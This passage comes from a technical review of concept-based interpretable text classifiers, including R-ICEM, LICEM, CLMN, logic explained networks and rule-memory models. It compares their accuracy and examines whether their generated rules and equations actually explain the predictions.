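| CLINC-OOS requests | 12.53 | 74.90 | 76.90 | 85.14 | 82.22 |

On the Italian comments, Mixtral reached 84.17% when its prompt included a few examples, about the same as LICEM. On movie reviews, asking Mixtral directly beat every concept model by at least six points. So the concept models don't always match the best black box, though they usually come close to a classifier trained on Mixtral's encodings.

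On CEBaB, the tree scored within four points of the rules written for each review. The same tree applies to every review, so users can read the whole predictor, and some might reasonably accept the lower score in return.

CLINC-OOS is the hardest case for the claim that the equations explain the predictions. Its requests fall into 151 classes, but the model has only four concepts, such as "action request" and "domain mention". Four yes-or-no answers have 16 possible combinations, so a fixed function of them can predict at most 16 of the classes. The tree scored 12.53%. LICEM received the same answers and scored 76.90%, so the 64-point difference must have come through the weights and offsets it generated for each text. An equation might give "action request" a large weight for transferring money in one text and for playing music in the next. Both labels would be right, but a reader couldn't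 tell from the concepts why the two requests differed.

The rule model's accuracy may also depend on how sharply the concept values separate true from false. With generative training, where a network learns graded values from Mixtral's labels, the rule model scored 17.72% on CLINC-OOS and LICEM scored 72.98%. With Mixtral's own 0s and 1s, the gap was two points. De Santis and colleagues say LICEM does better because weighted sums are simpler to optimize than fuzzy rules. Another possible reason is that a rule writer has less control over literals with truth degrees near 0.5.

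### Is bad service a reason for a good review?

In one published example, a diner wrote that the food was great as usual but came so quickly that "it felt like we were rushed". The review is labeled positive, and R-ICEM predicted this correctly with the rule "good food and not good service". L-ICEM's explanation was "+1 good food".

As a reason for the verdict, "not good service" is as odd here as it was for the happy diner, and the edited reviews in CEBaB contradict it, since better service raised their ratings. The rule does describe the text accurately, which is positive about the food and not about the service. Training can reward a rule for including any true fact about the review, whether or not that fact supports the verdict. But the description is ambiguous, because the self-supervised labels also give "good service" a 0 when a review never mentions service.

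A second version of the review adds that the restaurant was too noisy, but its label is still positive. R-ICEM wrongly predicted negative, using the rule "good food and not good service and not good noise", which makes good food a condition for a negative prediction. The second review also satisfies the first review's rule, so a reader who assumed that rule was general would have correctly labelled it positive. Despite the error, De Santis and colleagues consider the explanation for the second review reasonable.

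L-ICEM classified the second review correctly, again with the explanation "+1 good food". The explanation is less misleading here, but it doesn't show why the complaints didn't change the prediction. With truth degrees of 0, service and noise would add nothing to the sum even if their weights were large.

Other examples look even more like descriptions. In one, an Italian customer asks why the internet has been down since last night, and R-ICEM labels the message neutral using the rule "surprise and not joy and not trust and not sadness", which only restates the values of all four concepts.

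### What happens when someone changes a concept?

De Santis and colleagues trained their models with random interventions, then replaced predicted concept values with human labels during testing. On the Italian comments, these replacements raised the supervised models' accuracy by up to 10–15 points. With machine-made labels, R-ICEM and L-ICEM gained less than the average model.

The journal version reports, for each test, the area under a curve of accuracy gained as more concepts are corrected. With human labels, LICEM scored 2.88 to the rule-writing network's 1.29 on CEBaB, 5.42 to 4.55 on the Italian comments, and 3.14 to 2.21 on drug reviews. The rule-writing network scored higher in only one of six comparisons, on drug reviews with self-supervised concepts.

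Another measure, the causal concept effect, is the average change in a prediction when someone switches a concept from false to true. The 2024 results for CEBaB were:

| Concept | R-ICEM, supervised | L-ICEM, supervised | R-ICEM, self-supervised | L-ICEM, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Service | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Ambiance | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
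| Noise | −0.02 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.26 |

De Santis and colleagues conclude that the concepts strongly cause the predictions, which fits the results for L-ICEM much better than those for R-ICEM. The self-supervised R-ICEM classified 88.90% of the reviews correctly, yet switching its value for food changed the prediction by only 0.11 on average. The intervention also changes the vector used to write the rule, so the network may be writing a new rule to fit the new value. In the supervised R-ICEM, service had a positive effect, which contradicts a literal reading of the rule "good food and not good service".

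The supervised L-ICEM seems to give noise too much influence. It responds about three quarters as strongly to noise as to food, whereas in the human ratings of edited reviews, noise had less than half the effect of food. This comparison is rough because the scales differ.

Corrections may also fail when the input is unusual. In *V-CEM*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) mixed random noise into the inputs of several models, using datasets that included CEBaB and IMDb. Correcting concepts restored much of the accuracy of plain bottleneck models but barely helped concept embedding models, the design R-ICEM and L-ICEM are based on. The concept vectors in embedding models still depend on the noisy input after a correction. V-CEM instead learns a standard vector for each value of a concept and inserts it when a user corrects that concept. This made corrections more effective, and on clean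 CEBaB reviews the model scored 79.62%, close to the 80.12% of ordinary concept embeddings.

### Why the researchers moved to linear equations

By 2025, De Santis and colleagues had come to favor equations for text. They dropped the name R-ICEM and used the method as a baseline under the name Deep Concept Reasoner. The weights in LICEM's equations no longer have to stay between −1 and 1, and training penalizes large weights and offsets to keep the equations short and limit the offset's influence. Each explanation is a bar chart that shows every concept's truth degree multiplied by its weight.

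The new results favor LICEM, but the two versions of the paper are hard to compare. With human labels on the Italian comments, the linear model's score rose from 73.32% to 83.47% and the rule model's from 76.33% to 82.01%. Scores for the simpler supervised concept models didn't change, so the gap widened. With BERT as the encoder, the supervised linear model's accuracy on CEBaB fell from 91.33% to 87.89%, leaving it almost three points below the concept-free classifier.

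The journal version also adds a user study. In one task, 46 people with varying experience of machine learning compared a LICEM explanation with a rule and chose the more plausible one, or neither. Both experts and non-experts preferred LICEM's explanations, with nearly 80% of the experts choosing them. In another task, participants inferred the model's prediction from LICEM's explanation, and both groups did well. These tasks measure whether people like and understand an explanation, not whether it accounts for what the model did. A plausible equation could still leave out the information that determined its weights.

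The rules may also have been at a disadvantage because the temperature, which controls how many concepts a rule includes, was lowered from 1 in 2024 to 0.1 in the journal version. Suppose two of four concepts have raw relevance scores of 3 and the other two have −2. The first two get a relevance of 0.92 at the old setting but 0.41 at the new one. That is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the rule would omit both and make a poor explanation.

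*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) later gave another reason to avoid long rules. In its tests on animal photographs, the Deep Concept Reasoner's accuracy was 96.6% with nine concepts but only 26.0% with 85, while LICEM scored over 97% in both cases. The researchers explain the drop by noting that one wrong concept can make a whole conjunction false. That can't be the only cause, because a model with a single stored rule per class scored 95.3% with the same 85 concepts. But with more than 100 concepts, both kinds of rule model failed almost completely.

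The same paper tests LICEM on arithmetic word problems, where the concepts are the numbers in the text and the label is the answer. Some problems have the form a × (b + c), which no fixed linear equation can compute. LICEM can solve 3 × (4 + 5) by ignoring the first number and giving the 4 and the 5 weights of 3, but only because the network has already read the 3 and used it to set those weights. LICEM's average error was 0.74, compared with 1.00 for a model that used the true formulas. In this task and three image tasks, the researchers also replaced half of the input with noise and then corrected the concepts. The model with the true formulas recovered, but LICEM remained inaccurate even after they had corrected every concept.

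De Santis again used a linear combination specific to each input in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*. But in the 2026 paper, De Santis and colleagues object that nobody can check the expressions of LICEM or the Deep Concept Reasoner in advance. They propose a small, fixed set of expressions instead, as Debot and colleagues did for rules, but let users choose the form these take. No single form was best for every task.

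## What is CLMN, and what do its results show?

The Concept Language Model Network (CLMN) predicts each label twice, once with an ordinary classifier and once with logical rules. The classifier's prediction is the model's answer, and the rule serves as the explanation. R-ICEM and LICEM instead compute each label from the rule or equation they generate for the text, so a bad rule leads to a wrong answer.

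Yang posted the seven-page paper on 11 October 2025. It builds on the concept bottleneck of Tan and colleagues and on the Deep Concept Reasoner, but doesn't cite R-ICEM. Plain concept values lose information, and people can't read concept embeddings. Yang wants to avoid both problems and to represent how concepts modify each other, as "not" does in "not severe". In the abstract, Yang reports higher accuracy than existing concept-based methods "across multiple datasets".

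### One review, two predictions

Yang's example is a restaurant review that calls the food good, the room loud and the meal "not filling for the price". An encoder such as BERT first turns the review into a list of numbers, the text features. The concept layer then gives each concept three probabilities. With made-up numbers, they might be:

| Concept | Positive | Negative | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
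| Food | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Noise | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Service | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.91 |

This suits the restaurant data better than the single number per concept that Tan and colleagues used, because a reader can see, for example, that a reviewer disliked the noise but expressed no view on the service.

CLMN also computes an embedding for each concept by mixing a "true" vector and a "false" one according to a truth degree p, as concept embedding models do. There is no separate vector for "unknown". Yang gives no formula that connects the three probabilities to p, so the printed equations would allow the concept layer to label service as unknown while the embedding for "good service" is computed with p = 0.9.

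The classifier joins the text features x and all the concept embeddings Ĉ into one list and computes

F = ReLU(W[x, Ĉ] + b)

y\* = ωF + b′

where W, ω, b and b′ are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result y\* contains a score for each star rating, and the highest score gives the answer. Because x enters the classifier directly, it is a bypass around the concepts. Yang presents the embeddings as a supplement to the text features, not a replacement for them.

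The rule layer receives only the embeddings. For each rating, a polarity network estimates whether a concept counts for or against that rating, as the role network does in the Deep Concept Reasoner. A relevance network estimates how much the concept matters. A formula then combines the two networks' outputs into a second score, ŷ, for each rating.

Training adjusts all the parts together by minimizing

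L = L_prediction + 100 L_concept + 10 L_rule

The first term, L_prediction, measures the classifier's error in the rating, the second measures the errors in the concepts, and the third, L_rule, measures the rule layer's error in the rating. Yang defines L_rule twice, first with the rule layer's score ŷ and then with the classifier's score y\*. The second definition would make L_rule a copy of L_prediction and leave the rule layer untrained. It must be a misprint, because giving L_rule a weight of 10 instead of 0 raised the accuracy of the rules from 19.59% to 65.35%.

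### What the printed rule computes

The formula for the rule layer is a bigger problem. For each rating, the paper gives the score as

ŷ = minₛ max(1 − polarityₛ, relevanceₛ)

where the minimum runs over all concepts s. The Deep Concept Reasoner also uses each concept's truth degree, so its score depends on whether the text satisfies the rule. CLMN's printed formula contains no truth degree. The table compares what one concept contributes under each formula, and the smallest contribution becomes the score.

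| Polarity | Relevance | CLMN as printed | Deep Concept Reasoner, concept true (0.9) | Deep Concept Reasoner, concept false (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the concept hardly matters for the rating, and the Deep Concept Reasoner rightly ignores it. CLMN's formula gives 0.1, so one irrelevant concept is enough to rule out a rating that every other concept supports. For the third row, suppose that good food is strong evidence against a one-star rating, with polarity 0.1 and relevance 0.9. The printed formula gives 0.9 even if the review praises the food, so the praise cannot rule out one star.

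"Not polarity, or relevance" is equivalent to "if polarity, then relevance", so the formula checks whether every concept that favors a rating is also relevant to it. This describes the outputs of two networks, not the restaurant. The truth degrees can still affect the score indirectly, because they help determine the embeddings from which the networks compute polarity and relevance. But a reader can't calculate the score from the rule and the concept values. Being able to do so was the main advantage of the Deep Concept Reasoner.

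The same formula appears in *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification* (2024), which describes a classifier for medical images and which Yang doesn't cite. According to its appendix, the formula is "strange at first glance" but gives an irrelevant concept the value 1 so that the minimum will ignore it. That explanation is correct for the Deep Concept Reasoner but not for the formula printed beside it. A concept with a polarity of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.2 gets max(0.2, 0.2) = 0.2, not 1.

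CLMN's code may compute something more sensible than the printed formula, given the other misprint. The published accuracies don't show whether it does, because the networks could learn to predict the right rating even with the printed formula. They could set every polarity to 1, which would make the score equal to the lowest relevance, and then learn relevance values that produce the right rating, so the rules could be accurate without being meaningful.

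The rule layer also differs in other ways from what the paper suggests. Yang introduces fuzzy logic with the product operators and an example rule for apples: "not red and round, or crisp". With truth degrees of 0.4 for red, 1 for round and 0.7 for crisp, the rule comes to 0.88. The rule layer uses the minimum and maximum instead, which would give 0.7. It also couldn't produce this rule, which needs an "or", because it joins concepts only with "and".

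The layer also has no mechanism for keeping rules short. Barbiero and colleagues made the concepts compete for relevance, but CLMN computes each relevance score separately, so all the concepts can be relevant at once.

Scoring concepts separately also limits how well CLMN can represent interactions between them, although representing such interactions was one of Yang's reasons for using rules. As in the Deep Concept Reasoner, the polarity and relevance networks process one concept embedding at a time, so they can't directly use one concept's value to decide how another should count. In a phrase such as "not severe", the encoder probably has to work out the effect of "not" before the rule layer receives its input. Yang reports no test on negated phrases.

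### How to read an example rule

In the guide to the released code, Yang shows a rule for a review with good food and a loud room. The rule begins "food and not noise and not price", and the predicted rating is four stars. "Not noise" apparently means that the noise level was not good, since the same example marks noise as negative.

Including complaints in a rule for a favorable rating seemed odd in R-ICEM, where the only alternative was a negative label. It makes more sense with five ratings, because the noise and the price may be why the diner gave four stars instead of five. But the same faults could also lead to three stars, and the rule doesn't explain why the diner gave four.

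The word "not" is also ambiguous, because the embeddings have only two states. If "not good price" covers reviews that never mention the price as well as those that complain about it, it is true of 93.5% of the reviews in Tan and colleagues' data, which Yang used. "Not good noise", read the same way, is true of 94.1%. Conditions that nearly every review meets can do little to separate four-star reviews from the rest. Yang says that unknown concepts tend to contribute less to the rules than definite ones, but gives no measurements.

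### Accuracy with four encoders

All the experiments use one dataset, the CEBaB reviews with additional Yelp reviews and concept labels from ChatGPT, so the abstract's "multiple datasets" is inaccurate. The task is to predict a rating from one to five stars. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Plain encoder | CLMN, final answer | CLMN, rules | CLMN, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.49 | 69.26 | 65.35 | 85.85 |
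| RoBERTa | 71.21 | 71.56 | 64.68 | 87.52 |
| GPT-2 | 63.39 | 63.60 | 62.72 | 87.12 |
| LSTM | 47.54 | 47.19 | 38.08 | 75.65 |

CLMN's final answer is slightly less accurate than the plain encoder's for BERT and the LSTM, and slightly more accurate for RoBERTa and GPT-2. The four differences average almost exactly zero. This is a good result for anyone who wants concept values alongside a prediction, since one model can provide both with practically no loss of accuracy. But these results don't support the paper's stronger claim that adding concept embeddings to the text features makes the final answer more accurate.

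None of these differences is large enough to mean much on its own. If Yang kept the test split of Tan and colleagues, which has 2,185 reviews, BERT's 0.23-point drop in accuracy amounts to five reviews. With that many reviews, sampling error alone gives each accuracy near 69% a standard error of about one point.

Results also vary between training runs. Tan, Cheng and colleagues warn in *CBM NLP*, the guide to the code for their models, that setting the random seed doesn't fully control the network's starting values, and they recommend running the program several times. CLMN probably builds on that code, since Yang's guide uses the same folder and script names. Yang reports only one figure for each model, however, and no measure of variation.

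Always guessing the most common concept values would be roughly 73% accurate. BERT's concept accuracy of 85.85% is well above that, but the LSTM's 75.65% is only slightly better, so a reader can learn little about a particular review from the LSTM's concept values.

The guide to the code gives different results from the paper. It lists CLMN's final accuracy with BERT as 69.49%, but the paper reports that figure for plain BERT. For the other three encoders, the guide also uses the plain encoder's figures, and it swaps the accuracy with the F1 score, so RoBERTa's accuracy appears to be 80.92%, almost ten points too high.

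### Does the rule explain the answer?

CLMN's final answer doesn't pass through the rule layer, so deleting the rules from a trained model would leave every answer unchanged. The rules can influence the answer only during training, when their prediction errors help shape the encoder and concept embeddings that the rule layer and the final answer both use.

The rule therefore gives a second prediction, which sometimes differs from the final answer. With BERT, the final answer is right for 69.26% of the texts and the rules for 65.35%, so the two must disagree on at least 3.91% of the texts, or about 85 of 2,185 reviews. The minimum disagreement is 6.88% for RoBERTa, 0.88% for GPT-2 and 9.11% for the LSTM.

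The real rates of disagreement could be much higher, because the classifier and the rules may each be right about reviews that the other gets wrong. BERT's two accuracies are compatible with any rate from 3.91% to 65.39%. The true rate is probably nearer the lower end, since the classifier and the rules use the same encoder and train on the same ratings. Yang doesn't report it, though measuring it would only require comparing the two sets of predictions.

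Yang reports the accuracy of the rules separately for every encoder, and acknowledges that the rules alone would give worse predictions and that this gap means the concepts can't fully explain some final labels. Even so, Yang says that the rules provide "explicit derivation pathways for most cases". That would be true of the rule layer's own predictions if the formula worked as intended, but it isn't true of the final labels. Even when the classifier and the rule both arrive at four stars, the classifier may have relied on something in the text features that no concept covers.

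The classifier's design does not force it to use the concepts. It could give every number in the concept embeddings a weight of zero and become an ordinary text classifier with about the same accuracy. Yang reports no interventions and no test like Debot and Marra's, which measures how much a model relies on its bypass. It is therefore unknown whether correcting "noise" from negative to positive would change the rating.

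A user could instead treat the rule layer's prediction as the answer and use the ordinary classifier as a check, with a person reading any review on which the two disagree. The answer and the explanation would then come from the same source, but accuracy with BERT would be about four points lower. This approach would still require a formula that tests the rule against the concept values.

### Accurate rules from meaningless concepts

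Yang also trained BERT without the concept loss, without the rule loss, and without either. The accuracies, in percent, are the paper's most informative results.

| Weight of concept loss | Weight of rule loss | Final answer | Rules | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68.63 | 8.35 | 71.76 |
| 100 | 0 | 69.57 | 19.59 | 87.26 |
| 0 | 10 | 67.51 | 67.32 | 26.46 |
| 100 | 10 | 69.26 | 65.35 | 85.85 |

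In the third row, the model receives no concept labels, and nothing in its training ties concept names such as "food" and "noise" to their meanings. Its concept values are right only 26.46% of the time, which is worse than random guessing among three options. Yet its rules predict the rating with 67.32% accuracy, about two points higher than the full model's rules. Its rules would look just as readable and use the same restaurant vocabulary, but the words in them would have no established meaning.

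This is possible because the rule layer uses embeddings, which can contain information about the rating whatever the concepts are called, with or without concept labels.

The full model's concept accuracy of 85.85% shows that the concept layer has learned a good deal about what its labels mean. However, the accuracy of the rules isn't evidence that they depend on those meanings, since rules without them were slightly more accurate. Yang concludes that combining the two losses preserves the correctness of the rules, but the experiment measured how often the rules predicted the right rating, not whether their conditions were correct.

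Yang also says that the two types of prediction are less consistent with each other without concept supervision. If this refers to the final answer and the rules, the accuracies suggest the opposite, since they differ by 0.19 points without concept labels and 3.91 points with them. But predictions with similar accuracies can still disagree on individual reviews, so confirming either view would require counting how often the two predictions agree.

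The first row's 71.76% concept accuracy, from a model with no concept labels, is misleadingly high. Always answering "unknown" would be right about 70% of the time, according to the label counts of Tan and colleagues. The accuracy of an untrained concept layer therefore depends largely on how often it happens to output "unknown". That probably explains most of the difference between 71.76% and 26.46%, so the lower figure is best read as a sign that the concept values are arbitrary.

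The same row gives a rough idea of how much the results vary. With both extra losses off, CLMN learns only from the ratings, as plain BERT does, yet it scored 0.86 points lower. The extra layers may account for some of that difference, but it is larger than any gain or loss CLMN showed relative to the four plain encoders.

The highest final accuracy, 69.57%, came from using concept labels without training the rules. The full model scored 0.31 points lower. This difference is too small to show that the rules harm the classifier, but there is also no sign that they help it.

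Yang also reports F1 scores, but seems to use an unusually generous definition. The untrained rules in the first row have an accuracy of 8.35% but a macro-F1 of 39.52%, which would be hard to reach under the standard definition with so few correct labels.

### Is CLMN better than other concept models?

The abstract and the guide to the code say that CLMN is more accurate than existing concept-based methods, but the paper's tables compare it only with plain encoders and with versions of itself. The best available comparison is with Tan and colleagues, who tested a strict bottleneck with MixUp on the same enlarged data and the same four types of encoder. Their accuracy was higher than CLMN's final accuracy with all four encoders.

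But the results come from separate experiments, and even the plain encoders scored differently across them. So the table shows the change from the plain encoder within each paper, in percentage points, and the concept accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | CLMN, final answer | CLMN, rules | Tan, bottleneck | Concept accuracy, CLMN | Concept accuracy, Tan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.23 | −4.14 | −1.23 | 85.85 | 94.43 |
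| RoBERTa | +0.35 | −6.53 | −0.24 | 87.52 | 96.30 |
| GPT-2 | +0.21 | −0.67 | −1.72 | 87.12 | 93.58 |
| LSTM | −0.35 | −9.46 | +16.33 | 75.65 | 88.75 |

On this measure, CLMN's final answer does slightly better than the bottleneck with the three pretrained encoders. This is unsurprising because CLMN's classifier can use the text features directly, while the bottleneck uses only ten concept values. CLMN's rules are more comparable to the bottleneck, and they lose more accuracy than the bottleneck with every encoder except GPT-2. CLMN also predicts the concepts less accurately throughout, by 6 to 13 points, which is hard to reconcile with Yang's claim of "superior concept alignment". MixUp may explain part of the difference, but the earlier models had higher concept accuracy even without it.

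The bottleneck results also cast doubt on Yang's explanation that the rules are less accurate than the final answer because the ten concepts contain too little information. If that were so, a weighted sum of the concepts' values should also have been inaccurate, but with BERT it came within 1.23 points of the plain encoder. Some of that accuracy may be due to leakage, since the bottleneck trained its concept values jointly with the ratings. The logical form of the rules doesn't seem to be the problem either, because the same rule layer reached 67.32% without concept labels. The more likely problem is learning embeddings that work for the concept labels, the rules and the classifier at once.

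Concept labels made no difference to the LSTM in CLMN, although they greatly improved the LSTM of Tan and colleagues. It is unclear why, but the two LSTMs used different word vectors, and CLMN's barely learned the concepts, so it may have had little to gain from them.

The only published tests against the Deep Concept Reasoner are of the related medical classifier. *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification* reports 84.75% accuracy on lung scans for a version of its own system, compared with 55.93% for the Deep Concept Reasoner. The system's advantage is similarly hard to interpret, because it also combines concept embeddings with features from the original image, and the paper's detailed results don't give a separate accuracy for the rules. Yang's tables report the rules' accuracy separately, so we can tell that CLMN's accuracy comes from the classifier.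 No one seems to have published a replication of CLMN or a test of it on other texts.

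## Can one set of rules be learned for all texts?

When a network generates a new rule for every review, nobody can check the rules before the reviews arrive. Suppose a booking site wants to be sure that its classifier never labels a restaurant good when the food is bad. Staff using R-ICEM would have to inspect the rule for each new review. If one set of rules covered all reviews, they could read it beforehand and correct any rule that leaves out the food.

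A decision tree over concepts can learn one set of rules for all texts, usually with some loss of accuracy. But a tree makes yes-or-no splits, so the error in the predicted label can't pass back through it to train the concept encoder. Several newer methods use neural networks to learn the rules instead. They differ in how much of the prediction comes from the rules rather than from a network.

### Turning a network into a formula

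Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, train a neural network on concept values and then convert it into a logical formula. They run the training examples through the trained network and round every concept value and output to 0 or 1. This produces a truth table in which each row lists an example's concept values and the network's output. For each row with output 1, they write a conjunction of its literals. They then join the distinct conjunctions with "or", much as Barbiero and colleagues later merged local rules.

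On XOR, for example, concept values of (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) round to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The network outputs 1 for both, and the two rows give the same correct formula as the Deep Concept Reasoner's merged rules.

Ten concepts can produce 1,024 rows, so the formula is readable only if the network uses only a few of them. An early version penalized large weights and pruned connections in every layer. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that this limits what the network can learn and lowers its accuracy, which makes decision trees more attractive. Its version gives each concept an importance score based on the weights that connect it to the first layer, and training concentrates the importance on a few concepts.

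Rounding can still make the formula differ from the network. Suppose one review has values of 0.9 for good food and 0.4 for good service, and the network gives it 0.6 for "positive". Another review has values of 0.6 and 0.1, and the network gives it 0.3. Both reviews round to "good food and not good service". That conjunction is added to the formula because the network labels the first review positive, so the formula labels both reviews positive, although the network labels the second negative. A user can measure how often this happens on new texts, or use the formula as the classifier and accept its errors.

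### Words as concepts

*Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to questions from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. The model predicted a question's tags, such as the programming language C#, using words as the concepts. Nobody has to label these concepts, because a program can determine without error whether a word occurs. But the model ignores word order and would treat "rude" and "impolite" as unrelated concepts.

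One question asks which ".NET collection" to use and never mentions C#, but the model predicted the tag C#. The original method explained the prediction as "not C# and .NET". Because the word C# is important to the model but absent from the question, the method included its absence in the explanation as if it were a reason.

Jain and colleagues' version, LENp, tests each term by changing it and running the model again. Adding the word "C#" to the question makes the tag more probable, so LENp drops "not C#". It keeps a term only if changing it makes the tag less probable, which leaves ".NET" as the explanation.

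This test might also remove the odd conditions from restaurant rules. In the supervised R-ICEM, better service raised the prediction on average, so the condition "not good service" would often fail the test in a rule that predicts a positive review.

To build a global formula, LENp takes the most frequent local explanations for a tag, usually between three and ten. It tries every combination of them, joined with "or", and keeps the one most accurate on separate validation texts. Ten explanations give about a thousand combinations.

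Most of the tests used these formulas to explain other classifiers. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, Jain and colleagues changed the words in each explanation in order of importance and tracked the forest's confidence. The average confidence, where lower is better, was 0.05 for LENp, 0.50 for the original method and about 0.4 for LIME, a widely used method that gives each word a score. The comparison is biased toward LENp because LENp selects words by checking that changing them lowers the model's confidence, which is almost exactly what the test measures.

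Their test of global formulas is more informative. They added two meaningless words to the training texts, each in 30% of the C# questions and 5% of the others, so that a model would learn to rely on them. LENp's formula revealed this reliance in 80% of the runs, compared with 10% for the original method and at most 5% for LIME's global explanations. When each word appeared in 35% of the C# questions instead, the figures were 95%, 55% and at most 25%.

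People also seemed to find the formulas useful. In a survey of 26 people, nearly all with a background in computing, 22 identified a misleading word using LENp's global formula and 16 did so using LIME's scores. When choosing which of two classifiers would work better on new data, 19 were correct with LENp and 13 with LIME, which is no better than guessing. Reading a global explanation can therefore reveal a faulty classifier before anyone uses it, although correcting the formula would not correct the classifier.

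### Selecting from a memory of rules

The Concept-Based Memory Reasoner of Debot and colleagues makes its rules part of the prediction. Training produces a fixed set of rules, each of which gives every concept one of three roles: positive, negative or irrelevant. For a new text, one network estimates the concepts, and another estimates how suitable each rule is. The probability of the label is

p(y = 1 | x) = Σⱼ p(j | x) · Πᵢ ℓᵢⱼ

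where p(j | x) is the probability of selecting rule j for text x. The literal ℓᵢⱼ is the truth degree of concept i if its role in rule j is positive, 1 minus the truth degree if the role is negative, and 1 if the concept is irrelevant.

Suppose the memory holds two rules for "positive": A, "good food and good service", and B, "good food and not noisy". The review with 0.9 for good food, 0.3 for good service and 0.6 for noisy scores 0.27 under A and 0.36 under B. If the selector gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, the result is 0.054 + 0.288, or about 0.34. The result cannot exceed 0.36 whatever probabilities the selector gives the two rules, so the selector cannot make this review positive.

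The same reasoning works before any review arrives. With yes-or-no concepts, there are only eight cases to check:

| Concepts | Rule A | Rule B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad food (four cases) | False | False | Negative |
| Good food, good service, quiet | True | True | Positive |
| Good food, bad service, noisy | False | False | Negative |
| Good food, good service, noisy | True | False | Depends on the selector |
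| Good food, bad service, quiet | False | True | Depends on the selector |

The booking site can now be certain that bad food never leads to a positive label, whichever rule the selector chooses. But good food and good service might not always lead to one, because the selector might choose rule B for a noisy restaurant.

Debot and colleagues automate this check. They write the memory as one logical formula:

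y ⇔ (rule 1 selected and rule 1 true) or (rule 2 selected and rule 2 true) or …

They add the condition that the model selects exactly one rule, then test whether a desired property holds whichever rule it selects. In a model trained on photographs of faces, they verified that the model never predicts wavy hair for a bald person. This guarantee holds only for the concepts as the encoder estimates them, so the model can still predict wavy hair if the encoder mistakes a bald head for hair.

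The check is useful only if the rules restrict the selector. Debot and colleagues' proof shows that three badly chosen rules let it produce any answer. Training therefore rewards rules that describe the positive examples they apply to. For each concept, a rule's score is multiplied by 1 if its literal matches the example, 0.5 if it ignores the concept, and 0 if its literal contradicts the example. If a rule covers examples with both good and bad service, it scores best by ignoring service. A rule can still ignore every concept, but its score will be low.

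Like R-ICEM's rules, these descriptions can include facts that are true of the reviews but not reasons for the rating. Debot and colleagues print two of the rules learned from CEBaB. The rule for positive reviews requires that neither the food nor the ambiance is bad and that the review doesn't mention noise. The rule for negative reviews requires that none of food, ambiance and noise is good. Most CEBaB reviews don't mention noise, which probably explains why the rule for positive reviews includes that condition.

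"Bad" and "unknown" are separate concepts here, which removes the ambiguity of "not good". But a review that mentions only the service satisfies both rules, whether it praises the service or criticizes it. The label then depends on which rules the selector chooses for that review.

On CEBaB, with reviews classified as positive or negative, the model reached 85.14% accuracy. A decision tree scored 83.15%, boosted trees 83.80% and a classifier without concepts 88.67%. All the concept models used concepts rounded to 0 or 1. The Deep Concept Reasoner scored only 67.30%, about 20 points below the R-ICEM results on CEBaB, so this version may have trained badly.

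The selector can also make up for missing concepts. On digit addition without the concepts for 0 and 1, the model reached 94.65% accuracy, well above the limit of about 82% for a fixed function of the remaining concepts. On faces, accuracy stayed high however many concepts Debot and colleagues removed. But the more the selector contributes, the less a reader can learn from the rules.

People can correct the memory during training by adding rules or by preventing a concept from having a certain role. In one test, Debot and colleagues made the memory too small for all the correct rules of digit addition, and the model learned wrong ones. When they added some correct rules by hand halfway through training, the model learned the others in every run. The method explains negative predictions less well, because the selected rule is then just one that the text fails to satisfy, and training doesn't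 require that rule to describe the text.

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) also uses the memory of rules to predict concepts. An encoder estimates only a few concepts, and the stored rules derive the others from them, so a reader can also see why the model predicts a concept. A network still selects each rule, using the earlier concepts and an embedding of the input.

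### Logic gates without a selector

A model can avoid the selector by applying the same logical operations to every input. *LogicCBMs*, a 2026 computer vision conference paper by Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, inserts a layer of logic gates between the concepts and a weighted sum. Each gate takes two concepts, and training determines which of 16 operations it performs. There are 16 because two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations, and an operation can return true or false for each.

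Fuzzy versions of the operations make this trainable. For example, "either A or B but not both" becomes a + b − 2ab, which gives 0.66 for values of 0.9 and 0.3. Gates also solve the earlier four-concept restaurant problem, which no weighted sum of the concepts can solve. One gate can compute "good food and good service" and another "good ambiance and good noise level", and applying a cut-off of 0.5 to their sum gives the right answer.

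Vemuri and colleagues tested the method only on images. Their model identified bird species with 81.13% accuracy, compared with 75.20% for an ordinary concept bottleneck. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reached 68.46%, compared with 55.39%. In artificial tasks with known rules, the model found the correct formulas. When given the true bird concepts directly, without an image encoder, it scored 64%, compared with 51% for a Logic Explained Network.

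The gates are easier to read than a neural network, but interpreting them takes some care. Pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs, so sharing a gate doesn't show that two concepts belong together. The printed formula also multiplies each operation's result by a learned weight and takes the largest product. If "and" has a weight of 0.6 and "or" has 0.4, "and" gives the largest product when both concepts are true, but "or" does when only one is. The gate performs one fixed operation only if one weight is much larger than the rest.

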